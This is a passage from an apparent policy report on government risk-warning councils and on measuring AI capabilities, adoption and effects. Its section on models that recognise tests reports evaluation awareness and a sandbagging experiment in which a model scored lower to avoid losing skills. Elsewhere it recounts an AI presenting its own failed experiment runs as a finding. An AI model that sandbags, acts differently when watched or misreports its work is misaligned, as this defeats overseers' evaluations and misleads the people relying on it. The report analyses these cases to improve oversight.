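The expensive lessons were harder to act on. The United States used up much of its stockpile of high-grade masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced it. A minister who buys masks pays for them this year, while a successor may get the benefit. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although by the researchers' estimate a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

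Officials also remember false alarms. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread beyond one army base. Some of those vaccinated developed a form of paralysis, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. This gave later officials an obvious reason to be careful, though it is hard to prove that it made them slower to act.

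### How often a warning will be right

Even a good council will raise more false alarms than true ones if real threats are rare. Suppose it examines 1,000 possible threats, of which 50 are real. If it catches 80 percent of the real threats and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, it will raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones.

| | Council warns | Council doesn't warn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
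| Real threat | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No real threat | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | **135** | **865** | **1,000** |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings, or about 30 percent, are right. The same calculation applies to polygraph screening. The first three warnings a new minister receives have about a one in three chance of all being false. The minister may then stop reading them, even though the council is performing as promised. The warnings are still very informative, because each one raises the probability of a real threat from 5 percent to about 30 percent, and when the council doesn't warn, the probability falls to about 1 percent.

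Whether to act depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that acting now would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting. On average, acting pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

If an outbreak would cost £10 billion and early measures would prevent half of the damage, a 5% chance of an outbreak makes those measures worth £250 million (0.05 × 0.5 × £10 billion). After a warning that raises the chance to about 30%, they are worth about £1.5 billion. If they cost £1 billion, the minister should then go ahead, knowing that the money will be wasted seven times out of ten. If they cost £2 billion, the minister should refuse, and that decision is reasonable even if the outbreak turns out to be real.

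A government can often take a cheaper first step, such as asking a second team to check the warning. If that team is as accurate as the council and its mistakes are unrelated, a second warning raises the probability to about 77 percent, which easily justifies spending £2 billion. If the second team disagrees, the probability drops to about 9 percent. In practice, teams often make related mistakes, as Israel's three agencies did in 2023.

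A council could also improve its reputation by warning less often. If it caught only 60 percent of real threats but cut its false-alarm rate to 3 percent, just over half of its warnings would be right, but it would miss 20 real threats instead of 10. If acting on each warning costs £1 billion, this stricter council is the better choice as long as a true warning saves less than about £7.7 billion. Above that, the council that warns more often is better. A minister who worries mainly about catastrophes should therefore tell the council, before its first false alarm, that it won't be punished for false alarms.

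Nobody knows the real figures for pandemics or dangerous AI models, because there have been too few cases. A council can still record every threat it considered, including those it decided not to mention, and estimate its error rates for the more common kinds. Averages are also a poor guide when a loss would be ruinous, which is why people sensibly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

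### What the Covid-19 Inquiry asked for

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry blamed the advice as well as the failure to act on it. Its 2024 *Module 1 Report* found that advisers had too little freedom to dissent and that ministers rarely challenged what they heard. In her statement on the report, the inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, called for outside experts to guard against "the acute problem of groupthink".

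It is easy to diagnose groupthink in hindsight. The four best-known pandemics of the century before Covid-19, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, were all flu, so experts had good reason to think the next one would be too. Their mistake was preparing so little for any other disease. An outside red team might well have caught this, since newcomers to a subject ask questions like "What if it isn't flu?" But assigned critics tend to be less effective than sincere ones, and the Inquiry couldn't test whether planners would have listened.

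The ninth of the Inquiry's ten recommendations was that all four UK governments should bring in red teams from outside the civil service to challenge their emergency planning. The tenth, which Hallett considered the most important, was an independent body set up by law. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) lists the body's proposed duties, including advising on strategy, assessing how ready the country was and recommending what it still needed. The body was to start work within 12 months, before Parliament had passed the necessary law.

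In its first answer, in January 2025, the government agreed that independent advice was essential but didn't commit to a new body, adding that government must remain accountable for policy and spending (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). It also agreed that red teams were useful, but didn't mention outsiders. In her March reply, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), Hallett detected "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action".

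In July, the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) rejected the statutory body and promised panels of experts instead. Each panel would have a chair from outside government, read the plans for one major risk and interview the officials responsible. The government would publish the panel's conclusions and what it had done about them, except where secrecy prevented it. Work was due to start in April 2026.

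That month a member of Parliament asked which plans had been examined. The minister's written answer, *UK Resilience Academy* (Jarvis, 2026), mentioned only a pilot held the previous December. In July, the Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), still described the full programme as yet to come.

| The Inquiry asked for | The government offered | Progress by July 2026 |
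|---|---|---|
| Red teams from outside government | Red-teaming led by the Government Office for Science | A dedicated team challenged the assessment of all 23 emergency response capabilities |
| An independent statutory body, with an interim version by July 2025 | Expert panels | One pilot |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Large national exercises every year from 2026 to 2030, not necessarily on pandemics | Exercise Pegasus, the largest so far, in autumn 2025 |
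| Published findings within three months of each exercise | Publication in up to 12 months | Pegasus report expected in winter 2026 |

The red-teaming is real progress, although the people doing it answer to the government they are challenging. Pegasus has already been useful, because its early findings went into a pandemic strategy the government published in March 2026.

The argument about accountability is weak, because a body that can only advise takes no decisions away from ministers. The government's better argument is that the National Audit Office and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee already examine its plans. Panels may also have deeper knowledge of each risk than one general body could. But a panel disbands after it reports, and Hallett's main complaint was that no single, permanent organisation had the job of checking.

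The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, concluded that the government "appears complacent". It also counted dozens of committees, strategies and plans for resilience, most of them unconnected. This gives some support to the government's reluctance to create another body, though the committee wanted a cabinet minister with no other job to take charge of them all.

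### Where to put a council

Each possible home for a council offers something that the others lack.

| Placement | Access to the client | Independence | Access to secrets | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's office | Best, while the leader is interested | Weak | Usually full | Often short |
| Inside a department | Good if it reports to the minister | Depends on the minister | Good within the department | Can last decades, but one order may end it |
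| Under a legislature | Good with committees, poor with ministers | Strong against ministers, weaker against party leaders | Slow or partial | Good if many members use it |
| Outside government | By invitation | Strong if it has several funders | Needs security clearances | Doesn't depend on any one government |

An office near the leader hears about decisions before they are made, but it is also exposed to changes in the leader's interests. Edward Heath set up the Central Policy Review Staff in Britain's Cabinet Office in 1971 to think about long-term policy for the whole cabinet. Margaret Thatcher closed it in 1983, a year after its paper on radical cuts to public spending leaked. In Washington, the White House created a directorate for global health security after the Ebola epidemic, and John Bolton, then national security adviser, merged it into other teams in 2018. Former members later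 argued that this slowed the response to Covid-19. Bolton's supporters replied that many of the same experts had continued the same work. There is no way to know how the response would have gone without the merger.

Departments keep offices longer, as the Pentagon did with the Office of Net Assessment for half a century before Hegseth ordered its closure. They also have the detailed knowledge. But an office inside a department will sometimes have to tell its own minister that the department's biggest programme is failing.

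Legislatures have less reason to hide such news, but they usually hear it late and can't act on it quickly. They also close advisory offices, as Congress did when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. Outside groups can publish what they like, but a think tank that hasn't seen the classified version of a plan may spend months criticising a weakness that officials have already fixed.

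A government that can afford two councils could have a small one give the minister urgent and secret advice, and a second one, under the legislature, ask in public what happened to the first council's warnings. The second council would need a legal right to see the list of those warnings, even if only in private.

### A legal duty without the staff

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office had better legal protection than almost any other body of this kind. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of weapons scandals and gave it direct access to the defense secretary and Congress. By law, no weapon can go into full production without the office's approval, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

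In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office's staff and ended its contracts without needing to change that law. He called much of its work redundant and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office had been costing about $377 million. An August 2026 letter from members of the congressional armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), which draws on the full text of GAO's audit, reports that authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30. (CBS News gave the starting figure as 118, perhaps because it counted employees instead of posts.) The office had also cut the list of weapons programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. Even so, there are now almost six programmes for each civilian post, compared with about two before.

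GAO reported in June 2026 that staff had lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor's work had stopped. They also had less secure office space for reading classified material. The cuts removed the senior civilian deputies, who could argue with generals as near equals and kept the office running when its director changed.

The law also left gaps. The Pentagon develops some weapons through a faster route known as the middle tier, and by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such projects. Its staff told GAO that the armed services might use this route to avoid testing.

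GAO found that the reorganisation had simplified some procedures, and nobody has yet shown that a faulty weapon reached soldiers because of the cuts. The evidence that the cuts did harm comes mostly from the remaining staff, who could be expected to dislike them. But staff are also the first to know when a test report has gone unread, and a fault in a missile might not show up for years. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, said that the change "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy", so the concern isn't confined to the administration's opponents.

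### Which protections help

A law and a fixed term make a council or its head harder to remove. GAO's head serves for 15 years, and the president can't simply dismiss them. For other officials, legal protection has worked slowly. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. In September a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

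After the cuts to weapons testing, Congress tried to protect the office's capacity as well. The defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties. The lawmakers who signed the August letter argued that he wasn't complying, but "enough" is easy to dispute. It would be easier to enforce a rule requiring 60 days' notice to Congress and a written reason before anyone could cut staff by more than a tenth. A determined secretary could still make the cuts, but lawmakers could object before the experts had found other jobs.

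Multi-year funding protects a council from a single hostile budget committee, but it offers less protection from the person who runs the council. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't withhold it, but in early 2025 the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that it didn't need any for the next quarter.

Publishing advice lets outsiders notice when the government hasn't acted on it. If the Cygnus report had come out in 2017, journalists could have asked about its 22 lessons every year. The weapons-testing office used to put its annual reports online, but by the end of July 2026 it had removed all the unclassified ones from its website. The law requires it to send Congress an unclassified version, but that doesn't guarantee the public can easily find one. However, officials who expect to read about their weaknesses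 in a newspaper may stop asking for frank advice. Publishing after a fixed delay of perhaps six months, with secret details removed, would give them time to fix the worst problems first.

A duty to respond is the easiest protection to set up and probably gives the most benefit for the effort. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to answer its independent climate committee's progress report by 15 October each year, though ministers remain free to disagree with it. The danger is a reply like the one Hallett complained about, with warm agreement and few commitments. A useful rule would require the minister to accept or reject each recommendation, name the official responsible and give a date. Since November 2025 the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) has linked to a public dashboard that tracks them, which at least makes it easier to see when a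 date has slipped.

### Buying the analysis instead

If offices are easy to weaken, a government might do better to buy analysis when it needs it. A ministry may want a virologist this year and a chip engineer next year, and it can't keep both on staff. It could hire two rival teams to compare their answers, and stop paying a team whose forecasts scored badly, whereas a mediocre government office may last for decades. Outside analysts may also be less likely to share the department's assumptions, which is why Hallett wanted red teams from outside.

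The weapons-testing office already worked partly in this way. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research group funded mainly by the Pentagon, provided much of the office's technical expertise and managed its test data. When the contracts ended in 2025, the institute's president told staff that it could no longer sustain its size. An outside group that depends on one client is hardly safer than an internal office, and may be more anxious to please. JASON survived the loss of its Pentagon contract in 2019 because another agency was willing to fund it.

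Contracts suit questions that somebody has already thought of. Excellent consultants hired in 2017 to improve Britain's flu plan would probably have improved it, but it is difficult to write a contract for noticing that the plan covers the wrong disease. The ministry also needs people who can tell good analysis from bad, remember what the last contractor found and chase officials for replies.

Outsourcing therefore makes the most sense for large, specialised studies and for forecasts that someone can score. A small permanent staff could commission this work and keep the record of warnings. It should also keep its own copy of the data. The Pentagon's weapons testers went without their data for two months, and having their own copy would have prevented most of that gap.

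## How a council could measure AI capabilities and effects

A council that tracks AI may never see some of the most important data, because companies hold it. The public figures measure different stages of the same process, so chip supplies can grow quickly and a new model can set a record while unemployment doesn't move.

### From chips to effects

AI companies use inputs (chips, electricity, money and skilled staff) to build models with certain capabilities. Their own engineers and researchers usually use a new model first, sometimes well before its release. Other organisations and the public then adopt it, and eventually it affects work, security and society. A model that helps with research inside an AI company can also speed up work on its successor.

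A small council could begin with one indicator for each stage. The delays below are rough.

| Stage | Indicator | Source | Delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | AI computing capacity added each quarter | Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales | 1–3 months | Some chips stand idle, and smugglers move others |
| Capabilities | Best score on a combined benchmark index | Epoch AI | Days after a release, but often months after the company first had the model | One number hides strengths and weaknesses |
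| Use inside AI companies | Share of research work that AI leads | The companies | Irregular | Each company chooses its own definition |
| Adoption elsewhere | Share of people who use AI almost every day | Surveys | 1–3 months | Daily use may be trivial |
| Effects | Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI | Payroll records and labour surveys | 1–6 months | Recessions and interest rates also change hiring |

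Inputs such as computing capacity usually give the earliest warning. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Figures for individual countries are less certain. Trade data for October, reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

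Effects are the hardest to interpret. Stewart's October summary links to an Epoch AI finding that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A month later, Bogaart and colleagues described an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by analyzing security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Incidents may have stayed flat because criminals haven't tried this, because defenders are using AI just as well, or because victims haven't noticed. A council would need to track both incidents and experiments, since incidents alone would show no change and experiments alone might lead it to announce a crisis that hasn't happened.

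### What a capability index measures

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while some score well and others badly. The best models often reach the top of a new benchmark within a few years or even months, and then it can't measure further progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method using 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. When enough models have taken the same two tests, their scores show how much harder one test is than the other. Old and new models can then be placed on one scale even if they never took the same test.

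Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(*C* − *D*))

This formula adds a slope to the one CAISI uses to compare American and Chinese models. *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope, α, determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are equally difficult on this scale, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

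The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had calculated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so five points equals a little over four months of progress at that rate. The new score was above the earlier trend, which could be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research, but Bogaart and colleagues rightly call it just one data point.

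Scores also change after release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166, three points below its November figure, a revision equivalent to more than two months of progress. Epoch AI now also publishes probabilities, including a 72 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These would be more useful to a minister than a ranking. The council should also keep a dated copy of every score, because it might otherwise mistake a revision for a breakthrough.

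Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't describe a model completely. Their method predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a software benchmark and too high a score for several Claude models on a test that involves images. Lee's separate scores for GPT-6 Astra were 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, the latter below the older Fable 5.1's 167. People fit the scale even less well. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A council should therefore never announce that AI has passed "human level" based on one index.

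The choice of tests also affects which model comes first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx. GDPx has 206 tasks from valuable fields such as chip design, law and biology, and when it was released, the best model scored only 12 percent (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026).

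Some benchmarks are bad. In October, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and couldn't get enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Safety filters also hide some of what a model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the filters passed about 8 percent of the tasks to an older, weaker model. The score was a fair measure of what customers would get, but it understated what someone who stole the model could do with it. Outsiders couldn't test the related Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public.

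### Tests that use real work

Most benchmarks favour questions that a computer can mark, but a minister worried about jobs needs to know whether an employer would accept the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, such as animations, architectural designs and small video games. People judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

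Fable 5.2 therefore beat GPT-6 Astra by four months of ordinary progress on one measure and did twice as well on the other. The two results are compatible because a client rejects a whole project over one bad part. Suppose a project has 20 parts, all of which must be acceptable, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each part right 92.5 percent of the time will finish 21 percent of projects, and raising that rate to 95.7 percent lets it finish about 41 percent. Measures of complete work can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, even if the underlying ability improves steadily.

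The Remote Labor Index tests only part of a freelancer's job. Each project comes with full instructions, so an agent doesn't have to find the client or work out what the client really wants. The 41 percent result therefore doesn't show that AI can do 41 percent of the job. With 240 projects, chance could also move the result by about six points in either direction.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI staff tested AI systems on the organization's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards they apply to colleagues. The top systems in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average but failed every task, because a manager would have sent the work back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying to finish, so 22 percent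 of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

By November Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. This result makes the models look weaker than they are, because Epoch AI had already dropped a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try. If testers remove every task that AI masters, AI will keep failing all the remaining tasks even as it improves. A council should keep mastered tasks in its records and report how many AI has passed.

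A council could build a similar test cheaply from its own government's work. It might collect 30 finished tasks, such as checking a grant claim or answering a parliamentary question, and have AI repeat them every three months. Experienced officials would grade the results alongside human work without knowing which was which. They would keep the tasks secret so that no developer could train on them. Thirty tasks are too few to rank models, but enough to show a minister how AI's performance on this work has changed over several months.

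### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

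Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Yet in an interview published in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

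These statements may not contradict each other, because Kavukcuoglu spoke weeks later, gave no figure and may have meant different gains. But a minister can't tell from the statements whether AI is making Google's research 5 percent faster or twice as fast.

The amount of code is a poor guide, because engineers can produce 45 times as much without making 45 times as many discoveries. The share of work that AI leads is a better guide, but it needs interpretation. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To reach the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project's forecasters calculated, AI would also have to make the remaining work about a quarter faster. The gain would be smaller if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments.

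Researchers' impressions aren't reliable either. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced programmers could use AI on. The programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. Today's systems are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to run trials.

A council could ask every large developer for the same three figures: the share of research tasks that AI completes without human correction, the time from an idea to a tested result when computing power is held constant, and the latest capability score of its best internal model. Companies can calculate the last one. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 includes the company's own version of the ECI, according to the contents list in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Once or twice a year, the council could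 also pay for a small trial in which some research teams work without the newest model.

### How quickly effects follow

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. But a hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to change its procedures, train staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, which fits Epoch AI's experience.

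If they are right, a council that spends all its money on capability tests will learn little about when the effects will arrive. It should also count how many hospitals have changed their procedures, how often employees let AI act without checking each step, and how many firms have redesigned jobs around it. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A council could measure that too, for example by recording how many days organisations take to install an urgent software fix, or how long a hospital can operate without its computers.

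The argument that slow adoption limits AI's effects is strongest for ordinary employers and weaker for attackers, since a criminal can use GLM 5.3 without a procurement committee's approval. AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt their own products, so AI research could speed up while most offices change little. A council therefore needs capability tests for security and AI research, and should rely more on adoption data when it advises on jobs.

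### Getting data from companies

Most of what governments know about unreleased models comes from voluntary agreements, such as those that let CAISI and UK AISI test models. Companies can share secrets without waiting for a law, and testers can change their questions as the technology changes. But a company can refuse an awkward request. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers, predicts that voluntary sharing will become inadequate as companies have more to lose from being open. It recommends that the White House science office prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail.

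The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a more formal route. The director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

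Thirty days may be too short, because the US government took about two months to organise a joint response after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, as Raul Brens Jr. points out in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026). Tess deBlanc-Knowles worries that a developer might rush to release a model instead of waiting for officials. The order has two larger gaps for a council. It covers only hacking ability, so a model that is dangerous only in biology wouldn't qualify. Access also depends on a planned release, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own researchers may never have to decide whether to offer officials access.

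A few laws now require AI developers to file reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also regularly send summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using models internally, which the federal order doesn't require. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

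Incident reports describe things that went wrong in practice, which no benchmark can do. But if reports double in a year, there may have been more incidents, or people may have become more willing to report them. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. NASA can use the reports to learn about dangerous runways, but not to calculate an accident rate.

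Whistleblowers may be the only source when a company hides a result. They often know about only one team or meeting, and some have a grudge, so a council should treat what they say as a reason to request documents. California protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks, but a programmer who happens to find a problem may have less protection. Egan and colleagues want Congress to protect AI whistleblowers more fully. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to do this.

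No single source is enough, so a council could compare a company's monthly report with its own tests, the incident record and what employees say in confidence. It would learn most where these sources differ. To get candid answers, the council would have to protect commercial secrets and publish only combined figures for the industry.

### Models that recognise a test

Even complete access doesn't guarantee an accurate result, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it might be in a test in about 13 percent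 of one set of safety-test transcripts. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 4 percent of real cases, but detects 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see harm in only 0.8 percent of tests. If the next version detects 95 percent of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.2 percent even though the model is no safer. A falling rate of bad behaviour therefore means little unless testers also report how often the model detected the test.

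Models can also score below their actual ability. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI, gave several models an arithmetic test along with documents saying that developers would remove some of a model's skills if it scored high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 to 34 percent. The scenario was artificial, and one old model's behaviour doesn't show how common this is. But the result matters to any government that attaches consequences to a test score, because information about those consequences may reach the model.

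Testers have several partial remedies. They can replay real work sessions with private details removed, so the test looks like ordinary use. They can train a copy of the model to do its best on the dangerous task and see whether its score jumps. With access to the model's internals, they can repeat Anthropic's experiment. A council that can only send questions to a finished product can't do most of this, so it should ask for deeper access before asking to send more questions. It should also treat a dangerous result as much stronger evidence than a reassuring one, because a model can hide an ability it has but can't produce a working attack on a browser without the ability to do so.

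### A sample set of tripwires

A tripwire is a threshold that a government sets in advance, together with the action it will take if a measurement crosses it. Officials agree on the response beforehand so that they don't spend the first weeks of an emergency arguing about whether there is an emergency. The thresholds below are illustrations, and a real council would check how often each would have been crossed in the past before adopting it.

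| Concern | Threshold | Owner | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up | The best ECI score rises 14 points in six months, twice the recent rate, and a second index agrees | The council's chief forecaster | Revise forecasts within two weeks and list every plan that relied on the old ones |
| AI speeds up AI research | An outside estimate puts a company's progress at three times its historical rate, and very probably above twice | The science adviser | Ask the company to wait 60 days before using its next model for research on stronger ones, while outsiders test it |
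| Attack tools spread | A downloadable model takes full control of the Chrome browser in at least 5 of the 41 tasks that Kimi K3 failed | The head of the cyber defence agency | Make government offices install browser fixes within 24 hours and send specialists to hospitals and utilities |
| Novices get help with biological weapons | In a trial with a harmless substitute, novices with a model complete twice as many laboratory steps as novices with a search engine | The health minister | Ask the developer to restrict the model, and DNA suppliers to check orders more strictly |
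| Jobs disappear | Employment in the most exposed occupations falls 5 percent relative to similar ones over two quarters | The labour minister | Send the legislature a prepared plan for income support and retraining within 30 days |
| Companies withhold data | A developer misses two reporting dates, or a whistleblower's documents contradict its reports | The head of the council | Ask the legislature to pass the compulsory reporting plan |

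The 60-day wait has some support in the industry. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones. Without a law, though, the science adviser can only ask companies to wait, and a company that fears a rival may refuse. The government should get each developer's written agreement well before the threshold is reached.

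Each owner should have five days to confirm that a measurement has crossed the threshold or to explain in writing why it hasn't. This lets the owner use judgment when, for example, Epoch AI revises its index. Fable 5.2's five-point lead over the earlier record wouldn't have set off the first tripwire. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled wouldn't have set off the second, but it came close enough to justify preparing the response.

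The browser tripwire may go off first. The best American models already take control of Chrome in about half of those tasks, and Mantell and Stewart estimate that downloadable models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber skills. If that lag holds, a model that crosses the threshold could be free to download in the first half of 2027, so the cyber defence agency should rehearse its response this winter.

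## The government bodies now assigned to watch AI

By December 2026, governments had given at least nine bodies some part in checking whether a measurement has crossed a tripwire. Most of these bodies can only advise, and the two newest American ones consist mainly of officials who already have demanding full-time jobs.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

In its annual defence law of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to set it up. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The law names 11 other members, including the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the officials in charge of research, purchasing, intelligence and finance.

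The committee must analyse how AI might develop towards artificial general intelligence, assess what adversaries could do with it, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. It must also assess how AI would affect military commanders, including whether they could override it, and what money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need. Unlike most advisory bodies, the committee has members who could put much of the policy into effect themselves, because they run the organisations that would carry it out.

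The law requires the committee to meet at least every three months. It also requires a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. The committee expires on 31 December 2027.

It isn't clear whether the committee exists yet. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up on time or held a meeting. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of public evidence proves little. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days.

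Even if it has kept to schedule, the committee will have met only three or four times before its report is due, and it has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who can draft a report that satisfies Congress but can't settle a dispute between the Army and the Air Force. They also point out that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. If the January report contains dated forecasts and records disagreements, the senior members probably took part.

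The committee expires on 31 December 2027, which is awkward because the same defence law gives a separate team until the next day to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems. Those assessments are compulsory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, so a powerful model that a few dozen war planners rely on might not be assessed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a White House task force on AI on 4 October 2026. He calls it the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that he had ordered the executive branch to use his preferred term.

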